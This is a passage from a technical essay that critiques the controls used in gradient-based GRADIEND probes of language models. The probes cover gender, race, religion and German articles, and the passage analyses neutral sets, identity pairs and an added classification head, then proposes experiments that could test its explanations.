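| GPT-2 | 0.984 | 0.985 | 0.984 | 0.006 |
| LLaMA | 0.981 | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.004 |
| LLaMA-Instruct | 0.977 | 0.976 | 0.977 | 0.004 |

BERT-base's second run failed to converge. In failures of this kind, the encoder gives both genders the same value, and the first few training steps determine whether this happens. The failure is detectable without neutral inputs because the correlation on gendered inputs also collapses. The other two runs converged but still scored only about 0.71 on neutral inputs, and BERT-large stayed between 0.62 and 0.66 in all three runs. The weak neutral scores in these models are therefore repeatable.

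Runs with nearly equal correlations can still score the same input differently. DistilBERT's second and third runs differ by only 0.002 in correlation, but their scores for the same input differ by 0.256 on average. Drechsel and Herbold note that scores for neutral inputs varied somewhat from run to run for DistilBERT and RoBERTa. With a single run, a researcher who finds that a neutral sentence scores 0.3 can't know whether another run would give a similar score.

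A further test applied the probes to gendered words that had not appeared as targets in training: "woman" and "man", "girl" and "boy", "mother" and "father", "daughter" and "son". The texts came from Wikipedia and averaged about 400 words, compared with 17 in the training data. The scores for "she" and "he" generalized well to these texts, so the probes did not depend on the style of the novels or on the strict filtering.

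In the two BERT models and DistilBERT, the probes still separated the other words by gender, though more of these words scored near zero. The researchers' explanation is that very few words can replace "she" or "he" in a sentence, whereas "girl" or "person" could often replace "woman". In GPT-2 and LLaMA, the separation was weaker but roughly symmetrical around zero. In LLaMA-Instruct, female words still scored higher than male ones, but both sets of scores shifted towards the male end.

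RoBERTa's correlation with neutral inputs was at least 0.953 in every run, but its probe seems to have learned a narrow distinction between "she" and "he" rather than a broader gender feature. A neutral set measures false alarms, which are easier to avoid with a probe that responds to very little. A detector for two pronouns is unlikely to respond to "vision" or "soon". BERT's probe did much worse on neutral inputs but better on "mother" and "daughter".

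### What a third class adds

The researchers treated gender as binary, so the gender experiment has no inputs between neutral text and the two poles. Race had three classes (Asian, Black and White), as did religion (Christian, Jewish and Muslim). For these, the researchers trained one probe for each pair of classes and could test it on the class left out of its training.

The researchers selected training sentences from Wikipedia using lists of matching words. One triple for religion is "church", "synagogue" and "mosque", and one for race is "Asia", "Africa" and "Europe". To train a Christian/Muslim probe, they hid "church" and used "mosque" as the alternative target, and did the reverse in sentences that contained "mosque".

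If a Black/White probe's direction runs specifically from Black to White, a sentence with a word from the Asian list should score near the middle. The Black/White probes instead placed Asian inputs on the same side as Black ones, acting as White/non-White probes. BIASNEUTRAL can't reveal this because its sentences refer to no race, so they can score zero on either a Black/White or a White/non-White axis. A third class helps because it has the general property (race) but neither of the two values in the probe's name.

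This result resembles that of the moral valence probe described earlier, whose direction turned out to run from bad to good. The probe works but is misnamed. The word lists may also call for caution because they mark race partly by continent. A direction that separates "Europe" from both "Africa" and "Asia" could reflect geography as much as race.

The neutral sets also control less here than they do for gender. BIASNEUTRAL consists of fiction, while the race and religion sentences come from Wikipedia, so the two sets differ in source as well as in the property. Neutral words from the Wikipedia sentences don't have this problem. The filters were also looser, and the researchers point out that these filters did not separate the name Christian from the religion, or colours from racial terms. The LLaMA models' tokenizer splits many of the target words into several pieces, and the method works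 properly only when one piece carries most of the meaning.

### Many features and no null control

Drechsel and Herbold have since turned the method into software. *The GRADIEND Python Package* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) lets users build training data, fit probes and compare the results. Its *Tutorial* on data generation, published under their aieng-lab name, shows how to create a neutral set by excluding target words, related words and whole grammatical categories, such as all determiners. Word lists alone would not be enough for many properties, since a language can express the same property through words that are not on the list.

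The evaluation tools offer the same two types of neutral input as the original study. The user can hide unrelated words in the training sentences or supply a separate neutral dataset. The user can also include identity pairs, which have the label 0. According to aieng-lab's *Tutorial* on evaluation, the main correlation excludes both types of neutral input. A second correlation covers all the data, and the package reports the mean score for each neutral set separately. It also plots the full distributions and can return every individual score.

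According to aieng-lab's *Core classes and use cases*, a separate neutral dataset is optional. The package uses it to test the encoder and to check that a decoded update has not damaged the model's general language ability. Without one, the language check uses the training sentences with the hidden words filled in, and ignores the target words when measuring how well the model predicts the text. This is a reasonable substitute for the language check, but it provides no new neutral scores for the encoder.

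The package paper also compares many features at once. The researchers trained probes on a multilingual version of BERT for 45 pairs of classes, covering gender, race, religion, English pronouns, German articles and positive or negative sentiment. To measure how the class Muslim relates to negative sentiment, for example, they take every probe with Muslim as one of its two classes and orient it so that Muslim is the positive class. They then feed in examples with negative words and average the scores. They repeat this for every combination of classes to build a table they call a cross-encoding matrix.

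Muslim was positively associated with Asian and Black and negatively with White, and it was the only religion clearly associated with negative sentiment. Christian and Jewish aligned more with White. The researchers suggest that the model may represent Muslims in a racialised and comparatively negative way. English "he" and "she" were related to masculine and feminine German articles in some grammatical cases.

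An offset in a single probe could produce some patterns of this kind. Suppose the Christian/Muslim probe gives neutral text a score of 0.4 towards Muslim, and the other religion probes have no offset. Each religion's entries are averaged over two probes, so the offset adds 0.2 to every entry in the Muslim row. It also subtracts 0.2 from every entry in the Christian row, where the probe counts with the opposite sign. The two religions would then appear to differ by 0.4 in their association with every feature, including those unrelated to religion.

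A constant offset can't explain why the Muslim row is positive for Asian and negative for White, so that part of the result looks more reliable than the associations with sentiment. The sentiment examples came from tweets and the religion probes were trained on Wikipedia, so a sentiment score could reflect the source of the text rather than its sentiment. Comparing positive with negative tweets removes any offset they share. To measure the offset itself, the researchers would need additional columns for neutral tweets and neutral Wikipedia sentences.

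Drechsel and Herbold averaged the figures over three training runs that converged, and the standard deviations between runs were generally small. They also repeated the analysis with the decoder-only model Qwen-2.5. But a systematic offset can recur in every run, and they say that stability across runs does not replace null controls. Since the comparison had no null controls, they present its patterns as hypotheses.

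## Identity pairs in a study of German articles

Drechsel and Herbold left neutral examples out of the training data for their gender probes. In the later study of German articles, Drechsel and colleagues included identity pairs, which are examples where the correct output is no change.

The researchers asked whether language models choose German articles by applying grammatical rules or by memorising which article goes with which context. German has six singular forms of "the", and the right one depends on the noun's gender and on its case, which marks its role in the sentence. Roughly, the nominative marks the subject, the accusative the direct object, the dative the indirect object, and the genitive a possessor.

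| | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

German has six definite articles for twelve singular combinations of gender and case, so most articles cover more than one. "Der", for example, is used with masculine subjects but also with feminine nouns in the dative and genitive. A researcher can change a model's parameters so that it becomes more likely to put "die" before masculine subjects, where "der" belongs. This change should not affect feminine datives if the model follows grammatical rules, but it may spread to them if the model has memorised associations with the word "der". Drechsel and colleagues tested such changes and concluded that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations.

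### Building the pairs

The sentences come from German Wikipedia. The researchers used spaCy, a program that analyses grammar, to label the gender, case and number of each article, and built one dataset per cell. Each dataset contains between 16,075 and 61,328 sentences, with about 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

Each probe targets two cells that differ in gender or in case, but not in both. The researchers trained 19 probes for each of six models. Four of the models are encoder-only: GermanBERT, GBERT and ModernGBERT, which are German, and EuroBERT, which is multilingual. (The other two are decoder-only and needed an added classification head.)

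The table shows how four of the twelve cells enter the training data for the probe that targets masculine and feminine subjects.

| Cell | Example | Factual target | Alternative target | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine nominative | "der Hund schläft" (the dog sleeps) | der | die | Target pair |
| Feminine nominative | "die Katze schläft" (the cat sleeps) | die | der | Target pair |
| Feminine dative | "mit der Katze" (with the cat) | der | der | Identity pair |
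| Masculine accusative | "ich sehe den Hund" (I see the dog) | den | den | Identity pair |

The other eight cells also supply identity pairs, for a total of ten. Three of the ten share an article with the target pair: "der" in the feminine dative and genitive, and "die" in the feminine accusative. Training cycles through the cells, so ten of every twelve steps use identity pairs.

To see why the difference between the factual and alternative gradients is exactly zero for an identity pair, start at the model's output scores. Let p be the vector of predicted probabilities, and let e_F and e_A be vectors with a 1 at the factual or alternative word and 0 elsewhere. The two gradients are p − e_F and p − e_A, so

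difference = (p − e_F) − (p − e_A) = e_A − e_F

The probabilities cancel when one output gradient is subtracted from the other, so if the two words are the same, the difference is zero however badly the model predicts the article. The gradients for the model's parameters are a linear function of these output gradients, so their difference is zero too.

### A zero target with a non-zero input

The encoder's input, the alternative gradient, does not cancel in this way. For an identity pair, this gradient at the output is p − e_F, which is zero only if the model gives the correct article a probability of 1. The encoder therefore has to map a non-zero input to a score that decodes to no change.

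Drechsel and colleagues chose the alternative gradient because models usually predict articles very confidently, which leaves factual gradients near zero and makes training unstable. A wrong article has a low probability and gives a much larger gradient. For example, if a model gives the correct article a probability of 0.99, the output gradient for that article is −0.01, while for a wrong article with almost no probability it is close to −1. In an identity pair, the alternative article is the correct one, so the gradients are small again.

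This makes the control easier to pass for confident models, because a tiny gradient leaves the score close to tanh(b_e). The encoder-only probes trained for 5,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, so b_e could move by only about 0.05, by the same reasoning as for the gender probes. An identity pair from a very confident model would therefore score near zero even if the probe had learned little about leaving other cells alone.

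### Where training puts the neutral point

The training loss never mentions a score of zero. It only measures how far the decoded update is from the correct one. For an identity pair the correct update is zero, so the loss is the squared length of whatever the decoder produces:

‖h·W_d + b_d‖² = h²‖W_d‖² + 2h(W_d · b_d) + ‖b_d‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives the best score for an identity pair:

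h = −(W_d · b_d) / ‖W_d‖²

If this value lies outside the range from −1 to 1, the best score is as close to the nearer end as tanh allows. The best score is zero only when b_d has no component along W_d. Any part of b_d at right angles to W_d adds to the loss on every identity pair, and no score can cancel it, so training tends to shrink it. The part along W_d adds nothing to the loss on identity pairs as long as the encoder produces the score that cancels it.

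Suppose the correct update is D for one direction of the swap and −0.5D for the other, because the gradient differences are shorter in one cell than in the other. Two quite different decoders then fit the data perfectly. (Tanh only approaches 1 and −1, so the fit would be very slightly worse in practice.)

| Decoder | First direction | Second direction | Identity pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_d = D, b_d = 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
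| W_d = 0.75D, b_d = 0.25D | 1 | −1 | −0.33 |

With the second decoder, the correct score for an identity pair is −0.33, and a score of 0 decodes to an unwanted update of 0.25D. A researcher who expected 0 would wrongly report −0.33 as a fault.

This is probably not a large problem in the confident models. Their identity gradients are too small for the encoder to move the score far from zero, so training can reduce the loss on identity pairs only by shrinking b_d. The problem is easy to check for, since the formula needs only the trained decoder. Removing b_d eliminates it altogether, because the loss on an identity pair is then h²‖W_d‖², which is smallest at h = 0. According to GRADIEND's *TrainingArguments*, the reference page for the package's training settings, the decoder includes b_d by default, but the user can switch it off.

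### Neutral sentences from the news

The neutral set comes from a news corpus of 300,000 German sentences from 2024. The researchers removed sentences containing determiners, third-person pronouns or the word "das" in any role, as well as very short sentences and those dominated by names. This left 9,570 sentences, about 3% of the corpus. The hidden words in these sentences are never articles.

The filters remove articles more reliably than they remove other cues to gender and case. German adjectives carry more of this information without an article, as in "kaltes Wasser" (cold water), where the ending "-es" fits a neuter noun. Drechsel and colleagues therefore describe the set as "largely free" of gender and case cues.

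Neutral scores were close to zero in all six models. The researchers held this set out of training, so the result isn't just a trained response, but the test is still fairly easy. No neutral gradient has "der" or "die" as its target, so a probe that reacts to those words in any context would also score near zero. The identity pairs were the harder control because some of them do contain those words.

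### When the labels are wrong

To check spaCy's labels, the researchers labelled 20 sentences from each cell by hand, 240 in all. SpaCy's labels were right for about 83% of them. Accuracy in individual cells ranged from 70% to 100%, but with only 20 sentences per cell, an estimate of 70% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

Label errors can make a good probe look bad. Suppose 5% of the inputs in a neutral set really belong to the two target classes, half to each. A perfect probe would score those inputs at +1 or −1 and the rest at 0, so the neutral scores would have a standard deviation of 0.22 (the square root of 0.05).

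Identity pairs avoid this problem because their zero doesn't depend on the label. If "der" replaces "der", the gradient difference is zero whether the noun is masculine or feminine. It is zero even if "der" is a relative pronoun meaning "who" rather than an article, which was one of the errors the researchers found.

The errors matter more for the question of rules and memorisation. Each dataset contains only one form of the article, so a mistake about gender or case moves a sentence between cells that share an article, which are the cells the study needs to keep apart. If feminine genitives are mislabelled as masculine nominatives, a probe trained on the masculine nominative data could affect feminine genitives even in a model that follows the rules perfectly.

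Label errors were more common for "des", where 10 of the 43 hidden words with that label belonged to the other gender, than for "der", where 4 of 73 belonged to another cell. Drechsel and colleagues found the same overall pattern in the cleanest datasets alone, which include those for "der", so label errors are unlikely to explain their main result.

### Results for the encoder-only models

The main measure is again the correlation between scores and labels. The labels are +1 and −1 for the two directions of the swap and 0 for identity pairs. Each of the twelve cells contributes the same number of test sentences. The correlation excludes the neutral news sentences.

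The last column shows the largest standard deviation the identity scores could have had. It is calculated from the lowest correlation, using the formula given earlier for the gender probes, with one sixth of the inputs in the target cells. The true value is smaller if the target scores were also imperfect.

| Model | Parameters | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation | Maximum spread at the lowest |
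|---|---|---|---|---|
| GermanBERT | 109 million | 0.907 | 0.984 | 0.21 |
| GBERT | 336 million | 0.953 | 0.986 | 0.14 |
| ModernGBERT | 1.06 billion | 0.813 | 0.950 | 0.32 |
| EuroBERT | 212 million | 0.506 | 0.729 | 0.76 |

(Two of the 19 probes have identical correlations in all six models, although one swaps "der" with "die" and the other "der" with "dem". One set of figures is probably a copying error.)

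In the three German models, identity pairs clustered around zero, as intended. Several probes come in two versions, which use the same articles in either nominative or accusative sentences. Excluding the doubtful figures, each encoder-only model has four such pairs of versions, and the accusative version had the lower correlation in 15 of the 16 pairs, a pattern the researchers don't discuss. In ModernGBERT, for example, the neuter probe for "das" and "des" had a correlation of 0.912 on nominative sentences and 0.813 on accusative ones.

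Labelling errors are one possible reason. In the hand-checked sample, 4 of 25 hidden words labelled as feminine accusative were really nominative, while none of the 25 labelled as feminine nominative were accusative. Nominative articles may also be harder to predict, since they often open a sentence, where "ein" (a) or another word might fit just as well. The accusative probes use nominative sentences as identity pairs, and less predictable articles would give those pairs larger gradients. Scoring the hand-checked sentences separately would help decide between these explanations.

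The researchers also made the target swap in cells where the probe had seen only identity pairs. In a feminine dative sentence, for example, they replaced "der" with "die". In encoder-only models, the probes often scored these swaps like the ones they were trained on. A probe could therefore score a feminine dative sentence near zero when "der" stayed "der", and near the end of the scale when "der" became "die". Training on identity pairs kept the score near zero when the article didn't change, but it didn't limit the probe's response to the nominative.

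Drechsel and colleagues take this as a sign that the models don't keep the cells clearly separate. The encoder scores alone are modest evidence for that, because in a confident model, almost every large gradient in the training data came from a target pair, and almost every gradient with a correct output of zero was small. A stricter control would use large gradients that should still score zero, such as those from replacing "das" with "dem" when the probe is for "der" and "die".

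### Why EuroBERT's identity pairs drifted

In EuroBERT, the scores for most identity pairs stayed centred near zero. Pairs containing one of the probe's two articles were the exception, and their scores shifted towards that of the target pair with the same replacement article. In the nominative probe, for example, the score for "der" replaced by "der" shifted towards the score for "die" replaced by "der", and the score for "die" replaced by "die" shifted in the opposite direction.

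The researchers suggest that a multilingual model may distinguish German articles less sharply, so that even the gradient for a correct article still contains information about the choice between articles. The output gradients show how this could happen. Suppose the only options are "der" and "die", and the model gives the correct article, "der", a probability of p. The identity gradient is then −(1 − p) for "der" and 1 − p for "die". In a sentence where the model gives "die" a probability close to 1 but the alternative target is "der", these entries are close to −1 and 1. The identity gradient therefore has the same direction as the target gradient but is smaller.

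The table shows how this would change the score, assuming b_e is 0, W_e · g is 3 for the full-length gradient, and the two sentences affect the parameters in the same way.

| Probability of the correct article | Length relative to the target gradient | Score of the identity pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.91 |

Training can't easily correct this. Before the tanh, the encoder is linear, so it can't assign 3 to one gradient and 0 to another that points the same way but is a third as long. It has to rely on some other difference between the sentences, such as signs of the dative in the context. If EuroBERT represents those signs less clearly, the encoder has less to use. Sorting the identity scores by the model's probability for the correct article would test this explanation, because the drift should shrink as the probability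 rises.

The reported correlations allow a rough check on the size of the drift. Suppose every identity pair that shares an article with the target pair drifts all the way to +1 or −1, and everything else is perfect. Probes involving "der" have three such cells and would reach a correlation of 0.64. Probes without "der" have two and would reach 0.71. EuroBERT averaged 0.58 for the 11 probes with "der" and 0.61 for the 8 without. The average is lower for probes with "der", as expected, and the low values suggest that the drift was large and probably not the only error.

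### A trained control, switched off by default

The identity pairs affected both the training and the selection of each probe. Drechsel and colleagues trained three versions of each probe from different random starting points and kept the one with the highest correlation on validation sentences, a measure that counts identity pairs as zeros. The good results for the German models therefore show only that a trained constraint carries over to new Wikipedia sentences from the same cells. The selection makes EuroBERT's poor result more convincing, because the drift remained even in the best of three runs.

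The GRADIEND package leaves identity pairs off by default, although its settings guide, *Training Arguments*, describes them as important for data with more than two classes, "so extra classes do not push the model arbitrarily". If a user keeps the default and trains a probe for "der" and "die", training does not constrain the probe on the other ten cells.

Including the identity pairs also changes what the package's main correlation measures. By default, GRADIEND treats a run as successful once the correlation reaches 0.5 (the aieng-lab tutorial on training gives 0.6). With twelve equally large cells, a probe that separated the target pairs perfectly but scored every identity pair at +1 would pass with a correlation of 0.74, higher than any of EuroBERT's 19 results. The evaluation tools that aieng-lab describes can also report a mean score for each class, which would expose such a probe.

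A researcher can use identity pairs for both training and testing, for example by training with pairs from eight of the ten cells and keeping the other two for testing. For the nominative probe, the feminine dative would be a good cell to hold out because it contains "der", so it is one of the cells where a false response is most likely.

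## How an added classification head disturbs the controls

In EuroBERT, only identity pairs containing one of the probe's two articles drifted. In GermanGPT-2 and LLaMA, the study's two decoder-only models, identity pairs with any article could land almost anywhere on the scale. Drechsel and colleagues think a small classifier they attached to these two models is the likely cause. They didn't test this explanation, but the equations for the classifier's gradients show how it could work.

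### A head that can read the noun

A decoder-only model predicts each word from the words before it. This was enough for the English pronouns because the name came before "he" or "she", but a German article comes before its noun. In "mit ___ Katze" (with the cat), "mit" requires the dative, so the article must be "dem" or "der". The feminine noun "Katze" determines which is correct, but the model has to predict the article before it reads the noun.

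The researchers therefore gave each model a second way to predict articles. They added a mask token to the vocabulary and put it in the article's place, so that the model could read on to the noun. They averaged the final hidden states (the last layer's activations) at the next few tokens and fed the average to a small classifier with six outputs, one for each definite article. They froze the base model while training this classification head, because otherwise the probes might have picked up changes from the training instead of the original model's grammar.

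The number of states to average is a compromise. In "mit ___ kleinen schwarzen Katze" (with the small black cat), the first two states after the gap cover only adjectives, and the noun first appears in the third. Averaging two states would miss the noun, while averaging ten would dilute it with later words. The researchers compared several lengths and chose three states for GermanGPT-2 and five for LLaMA. They call the resulting accuracy "not too great" for a choice between six words, but sufficient for training the probes.

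According to aieng-lab's *Decoder-only models*, a guide to using the GRADIEND package with such models, a head of this kind typically gives less sharp scores than an encoder-only model. The guide presents the head as an option when the preceding text gives too little information about the target. Its German example trains the head for three passes with a limit of 1,000 examples, so a researcher with more data could probably build a better one.

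### Correlations that random scores would match

In both models, the probes still separated their target pairs, with the two directions of the swap scoring on opposite sides of zero. Identity pairs with one of the probe's own articles drifted much as they did in EuroBERT, and those with other articles spread across much of the range from −1 to 1.

The table shows the correlations between scores and labels for the 19 probes of each model, with EuroBERT for comparison.

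| Model | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GermanGPT-2 | 0.510 | 0.616 | 0.711 |
| LLaMA | 0.505 | 0.579 | 0.670 |
| EuroBERT | 0.506 | 0.592 | 0.729 |

All of these probes would pass the package's default threshold of 0.5, although LLaMA's weakest would pass by only 0.005.

For a sense of scale, suppose a probe scores its target pairs perfectly, at +1 and −1, and its identity pairs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. An even spread over that range has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/3. One sixth of the inputs are target pairs, so the formula used earlier for the gender probes gives

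r = 1 / √(1 + (1/3) · (5/6)/(1/6)) = √(3/8) ≈ 0.61

GermanGPT-2's average is almost exactly this. A probe that assigned every identity pair a random number would do about as well.

The correlation doesn't prove that the identity scores are evenly spread. EuroBERT has a similar average, but most of its identity pairs stayed near zero and a few groups moved a long way. Weaker target scores would also lower the correlation. If the target pairs scored ±0.8 instead of ±1, identity scores with a standard deviation of 0.46, rather than the even spread's 0.58, would be enough to give a correlation of 0.61. Telling these cases apart requires the full distributions, which the researchers plotted for every probe.

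The difference is only faintly visible in the correlations. If drift occurred only in the cells that share an article with the probe, probes involving "der" should do worse, because they have three such cells instead of two. Their correlations averaged about 0.04 lower in EuroBERT, but only 0.02 lower in GermanGPT-2 and less than 0.01 lower in LLaMA. These small gaps are consistent with a disturbance that affects all articles, though the probes differ in other ways too.

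### How the head's mistakes reach the score

Suppose the head is a single linear layer with weights V, one row per article, and let p be the vector of its six predicted probabilities. For a target article y, the gradient at the averaged state is

Vᵀ(p − e_y)

where e_y has a 1 at article y and 0 elsewhere. Each averaged state receives an equal share of this gradient, and backpropagation carries it down into the base model's parameters. (In a classifier with more layers, V would be replaced by a matrix that varies from sentence to sentence, but the error p − e_y would stay the same.)

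In an identity pair, y is the correct article. If the head assigns y a probability of 0.98, the entry for y in p − e_y is −0.02. If the head assigns it 0.5, the entry is −0.5, which is 25 times as large, although the correct output is zero in both cases.

Every step from p − e_y to the encoder's value before the tanh is linear, apart from the constant b_e. So for a given sentence, each article k has a number w_k, the amount by which one unit of error on that article changes this value. Adding up the errors gives

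W_e · g = Σ p_k w_k − w_y

For an identity pair, this can be rearranged as

W_e · g = (1 − p_y)(w̄ − w_y)

where w̄ is the average of w_k over the wrong articles, weighted by their probabilities. The first factor is the total probability that the head gives to wrong articles. The second depends on which wrong articles receive it.

If the w_k don't vary between sentences, this value is zero for every possible set of mistakes only if all six w_k are equal, and then the target pairs also score zero. A linear probe that separates "der" from "die" therefore has to respond to some of the head's mistakes, unless it can use differences between the sentences, such as signs of the dative in the context.

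A probe for "der" and "die" might have w = −1.5 for "der", 1.5 for "die" and 0 for the other four articles, with b_e = 0. If "die" is correct, the head assigns it probability 1, and the alternative target is "der", then the value before the tanh is 3 and the score is 0.995. The table shows the same probe's results for identity pairs.

| Identity pair | Head's probabilities | Value before tanh | Score |
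|---|---|---|---|
| den → den | den 0.98, der 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| den → den | den 0.5, der 0.5 | −0.75 | −0.64 |
| den → den | den 0.5, die 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| den → den | den 0.5, dem 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| der → der | der 0.98, die 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| der → der | der 0.5, die 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.91 |

The article "den" is irrelevant to this probe, yet its identity pairs can score from −0.64 to 0.64, depending on which wrong article the head favours in each sentence. If the head favours "der" about as often as "die", the mean will be near zero and the fault will be visible only in the spread. The last row shows the kind of drift seen in EuroBERT.

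This account is inferred from the equations, and the study did not measure it. It explains why a weak head would affect identity pairs more than target pairs, which have large gradients even when the head is certain.

A very confident model can pass this control even if its w values differ a lot, so gradient size is a confound in comparisons between models. The English gender study also supports this. In that study, Drechsel and Herbold gave the encoder factual gradients, and in GPT-2 it separated "she" from "he" almost perfectly. The input for an identity pair is in effect a factual gradient too, so it can carry plenty of information about the word, and the German probes had to learn to score it as zero in ten of the twelve cells.

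### Large gradients also change what the probe learns

In encoder-only models, target swaps in cells that had supplied only identity pairs often scored like the trained swaps. In the decoder-only models, the scores for these target swaps often clustered around zero, which Drechsel and colleagues again attribute to the added classification head.

The formula suggests a more specific reason. The encoder learns from the identity pairs only how to treat the gradients they contain. In a confident model these are tiny, so the encoder learns very little about how to treat a large gradient from a feminine dative sentence. A weak head produces large gradients on the identity pairs, so training pushes the encoder to respond less to sentences from those cells. A swap in the same cell would then score lower. On this view, a weak head makes the constraint harder to satisfy but increases its influence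 on the probe.

This affects the study's question about rules and memorisation. A near-zero score for a swap in an untrained cell looks like evidence that the model treats the cells separately, as it should if it follows grammatical rules. Drechsel and colleagues tentatively suggest that larger models memorise less, partly on the basis of LLaMA's encoder scores. But LLaMA, with 3.2 billion parameters, is both the largest model in the study and one of the two with an added head. GermanGPT-2 has only 124 million parameters, and its scores for swaps also tended to cluster near zero, so size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

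Their other evidence for the trend comes from changing the models' parameters. Applying the update that makes "der" more likely before feminine subjects also raised its probability in feminine datives and genitives in every model except LLaMA. This result doesn't rely on the encoder's scores, but it isn't fully independent of the added head, because the decoder that produced the update was trained on gradients from that head.

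### The neutral sentences took a different route

Both decoder-only models scored the neutral news sentences close to zero, but the gradients for these sentences did not come from the added head. The head can only output articles, and the hidden words in these sentences are never articles, so the researchers used the model's original output layer, which predicts the hidden word from the words before it. According to aieng-lab, the package does the same.

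The neutral inputs thus never passed through the added head or the averaged states. Their gradients would have been the same with a much better head, a much worse one or none. The head affected this control only indirectly, because the encoder had been trained with gradients that passed through the head.

A control can't reveal noise from a component that its inputs bypass. In the coffee trial described earlier, the equivalent would be putting the group that drinks nothing in a separate waiting room with no television. We couldn't use their steady blood pressure to judge how the election results affected everyone else. The neutral set also fails Bots and colleagues' second condition for a negative control, that it must share the sources of bias in the main comparison.

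The neutral scores may be good because the encoder learned to respond to gradients that enter the model through the head, at the tokens after the gap, and gradients from the original output layer mostly point in other directions. If so, the neutral result shows that the probe ignores a kind of gradient it never saw in training. Small gradients are a less likely explanation, because an ordinary word in a news sentence is often hard to predict from the preceding text and should therefore have a fairly large gradient.

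One way to repair the control would be to give the head a seventh output for "any other word" and include hidden nouns, verbs and adjectives in its training data. The neutral sentences could then use the same mask token, averaging and classifier as the articles. Until then, the closest substitutes are the identity pairs that spread out, which are those whose article is unrelated to the probe, such as "den" for a probe of "der" and "die".

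### How strong is the case against the head?

Two things changed together in the decoder-only results, the type of control and the output layer.

| Control | Original output layer | Added head |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | Near zero | Impossible with six outputs |
| Identity pairs | Not tested | Spread over much of the range |

Only two of the four cells are filled, so the results can't show which change caused the spread. Identity pairs may be harder than neutral text for a decoder-only model, regardless of the output layer.

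The best evidence that the added head disturbs the controls comes from the English gender study, where GPT-2 and LLaMA kept their original output layers and reached correlations of 0.984 and 0.983 with neutral inputs included. Decoder-only models can clearly produce clean scores. But that study also used another language, a simpler contrast and neutral words instead of identity pairs, so it belongs in the top left cell of the table.

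*Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) fills part of the gap. It tested ten decoder-only models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. These models needed no added head because they predicted every target from the preceding text. In one task, the text assigns colours, animals or objects to two keys, and the model has to complete a repeated key with its value. Drechsel and Herbold also trained the GRADIEND probes on neutral texts with a desired change of zero, so the neutral texts and the target pairs used the same output layer.

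These zero-change examples were neutral texts, not class words paired with themselves, so the bottom left cell remains empty. Even with the original output layer, methods that read activations generally detected features better across the ten models than the corresponding methods that read parameter gradients.

EuroBERT has no added head, yet its average correlation lies between those of the two decoder-only models, so identity pairs can drift without one. The head may still cause drift in other models, because the formula requires only uncertain predictions, which could come from multilingual training in one model and a weak classifier in another. The head also remains the better explanation for the spread among unrelated articles, which EuroBERT mostly lacked.

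Drechsel and colleagues also compared the 1,000 parameters that each probe's decoder changes most. As a control, they used four probes that each swap a different pair of articles. The highest overlap between any two of these probes was about 27% in each of the three German encoder-only models, but 51% in EuroBERT, 52% in GermanGPT-2 and 48% in LLaMA. The three models with higher overlap are also the ones with disturbed identity pairs. With six models this could be a coincidence, but it is weak evidence of a shared cause beyond the added head, such as less certain predictions.

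Other differences between the two groups of models complicate the comparison:

- The decoder-only probes had a learning rate ten times as high. Over 5,000 steps, this lets the constant b_e move by up to about 0.5 instead of 0.05, which could shift an identity score from 0 to 0.46. A constant moves all the scores in the same direction, so it can't explain the spread, but a high learning rate may also leave the encoder's weights noisier.
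- The mask token was new to the frozen base models. The states after it may be unusual even before the classifier reads them, in which case a better classifier would only partly help.
- Some of the error appears in all the models. In the encoder-only models, probes trained on accusative sentences usually had lower correlations than their nominative versions. The same is true of nine of the ten such pairs in the decoder-only models (seven of eight without the figures that may be a copying error), so the head is unlikely to be the reason for this part.

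On balance, the head probably contributed to the spread, but the study can't say how much.

### Experiments that could decide

The easiest test of the explanation above is to sort the existing identity pairs by the probability that the head gave to the correct article, which requires no new training. If the explanation is right, the scores should cluster tightly where this probability is close to 1 and spread out as it falls. A wide spread among pairs at 0.99 would be strong evidence against it.

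The most direct test is to attach a similar head to GermanBERT, whose identity pairs scored close to zero with its original output layer. The language, base model, sentences and type of control would stay the same. If the identity pairs' scores spread out, the head is sufficient to cause the problem. The researcher could also stop the head's training at several points to see whether the spread shrinks as accuracy improves.

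Repeating the head's training from different random starting points would separate its mistakes from those of the base model. Two heads with the same accuracy can be wrong about different sentences. Drechsel and colleagues trained each probe three times, but they don't describe repeated training of the head. A given identity pair's score should change from one head to the next if the head causes the spread, and should mostly stay the same if the base model does. Each head would need several probes, since the probes' own starting points also add variation.

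An untrained head with small random weights gives each article a probability of about 1/6 in every sentence, so the error p − e_y depends almost entirely on the target word. With the w values from the earlier example, every "den" identity pair would score about 0, because the six w values average to zero. Every "der" identity pair would score about 0.91, the same as a target pair in which "der" replaces "die". An untrained head should therefore produce strong drift in the pairs that share an article and little spread in the rest. The wide spread in GermanGPT-2 and LLaMA would then suggest that their heads have learned something but make different mistakes in different sentences.

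A researcher could test the role of gradient size by rescaling all gradients to the same length before they enter the encoder. If the German encoder-only models pass mainly because their identity gradients are tiny, their clean results should get worse after rescaling. In the later comparison study, Drechsel and Herbold already score some of their other methods by the cosine similarity between an input and the learned direction, which also ignores the input's length.

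Rescaling the gradient makes zero a less obvious target for the probe's score. Suppose a model gives "der" a probability of 0.98 and "die" 0.02. The gradient for "der" still points towards more "der" and less "die", and only its small size shows that almost nothing needs to change. After rescaling, it could look just like the gradient of a real swap. The rescaled scores would show how much the probe relies on gradient size, but a non-zero score would not by itself mean that the probe is faulty.

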